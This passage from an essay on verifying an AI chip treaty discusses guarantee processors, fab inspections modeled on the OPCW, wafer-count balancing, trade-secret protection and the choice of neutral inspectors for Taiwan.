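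In a FlexHEG system, the guarantee processor would belong in the top tier because it enforces the rules on everything else. The AI chip could get less scrutiny if the guarantee processor controls all the data going into it. Memory and power components might need only a count and routine tests. The guarantee processor is also the easiest of these to check closely. It is far less powerful than the AI chip, so an older fab might be able to make it on a dedicated line. Its circuits would then be larger and easier to image, and no other customers' products would be nearby.

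The US military is developing a similar system because it depends on commercial factories that it doesn't control. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* describes quantifiable assurance, which means judging a chip by data collected at each step of its commercial design and production. Rambus, a chip technology company, says the government has published the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance for custom chips. These programs could give treaty inspectors tested methods, but they help one government decide whether to trust its suppliers. A treaty would need evidence that a rival government also accepts.

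### What a treaty could require of factories

A draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a separate article on chip production. The article's notes recommend monitoring high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as EUV machines. Monitoring so many stages would make it much harder to remove chips as they move between factories. The notes say that today's AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have large memory and specialized matrix-multiplication units. This is true of finished chips, but a die still on its wafer has no memory attached.

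The draft would also let members sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to each other, which would give countries a reason to join. Chip sales would be approved by default, but equipment sales would not, because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a country could join, build up its own factories with imported machines, and then leave. If monitoring proved impossible, the draft's fallback is to ban new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to confirm that they had closed or were making something else.

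Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors would identify the lithography machines inside a fab to learn what kinds of chips it can make, then use the number of machines and the floor area to estimate an upper limit on its output. Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production to confirm that the chips include any required controls. They could visit periodically or stay permanently.

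Inspectors can use an upper limit to spot a fab that reports more output than it could produce, but not to find a small diversion. At an average of 1,440 wafers a month for each immersion machine, the limit for a fab with 20 machines would be about 29,000 wafers a month. At the rated speed of ASML's fastest machines, it would be roughly three times as high. Inspectors could not detect the loss of 1 percent of the wafers within such a wide range, so they would still need the balance of individual wafers and dies.

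Wasil and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as one precedent. Its inspectors begin with a tour, draw up a plan, examine the plant and review its records, and spend more effort on facilities that handle more dangerous chemicals. The two proposals complement each other, since the draft treaty specifies which stages to cover and what trade to allow, and the OPCW's procedure could guide the visits. Wasil and colleagues list concealed factories as the main way to evade such inspections, and neither proposal includes a check at the gate that would solve this problem.

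### Trade secrets and neutral inspectors

A leading chip factory has more secrets to protect than inspectors would learn by monitoring a missile plant's gate. Its recipes, machine settings and yields took years to develop, and a competitor could use them to catch up. TSMC also makes chips for companies that compete with each other, so its masks contain several customers' secret designs. Even the wafer count is sensitive, because anyone who knew how many Nvidia wafers entered production in a given month could estimate the company's sales before investors could.

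Keeping inspectors at the gate, outside the cleanroom, would protect the recipes and the masks. Inspectors would count the wafers and failed dies leaving the factory, and could take their sample chips there too. The counting equipment could hide the totals behind hash commitments and report only whether they balanced. But inspectors could not check masks or watch the machines, so Aarne and Petrie's full oversight would be possible only on a line whose owner let inspectors in. Putting the guarantee processors on a separate line would also help, because inspectors could enter it without seeing anything else.

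Choosing inspectors is especially difficult in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but would not be bound by a treaty between the United States and China. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors. They might steal technology or study how to seize or disable the fabs, and Beijing might present their presence as a sign of its authority. Taiwan could more easily accept inspectors from an international body. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades although Taiwan is not a member, so the parties could arrange access without settling Taiwan's status.

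Arms-control treaties have used both national inspectors and inspectors from international institutions. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 33 of these treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states' own inspectors carried out 95 percent of the verification measures, as at Votkinsk and Magna. In multilateral treaties, international institutions supplied the inspectors for 47 percent of the measures, roughly ten times the share in bilateral ones. The paper recommends a new organization modeled on the OPCW for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because a state can't dismiss a neutral body's findings as easily as a rival's.

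A US–China agreement doesn't fit either model neatly, because the most important factories belong to neither party. Each government could send inspectors to the other's factories while a neutral team inspected those in Taiwan. Ilhan and colleagues also favor neutral verification authorities, as well as data sharing that protects confidential information, to overcome the industry's secrecy.

Neutral experts may be hard to find because most people who understand a leading-edge fab work for one of a few chipmakers or their suppliers, in countries with a stake in the outcome. Pay is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Gate inspections need fewer specialists, since weighing carriers and counting failed dies doesn't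 require knowing how to run the fab.

The inspectors would also need a way to start an investigation without a diplomatic dispute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have rarely demanded challenge inspections when a suspected violator had a powerful ally. They propose that unusual data trigger an inspection automatically. At a fab, the trigger could be a wafer balance that is off by more than an agreed number.

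Gate inspections could also add to China's worry about sanctions, because an inspector who saw deliveries arrive could identify the foreign companies that still supply its fabs. One possible compromise is to check only what leaves the fab, as inspectors did at Votkinsk. But without a count of the blank wafers going in, inspectors couldn't compare inputs with outputs, so they would have to catch every wafer and die on the way out.
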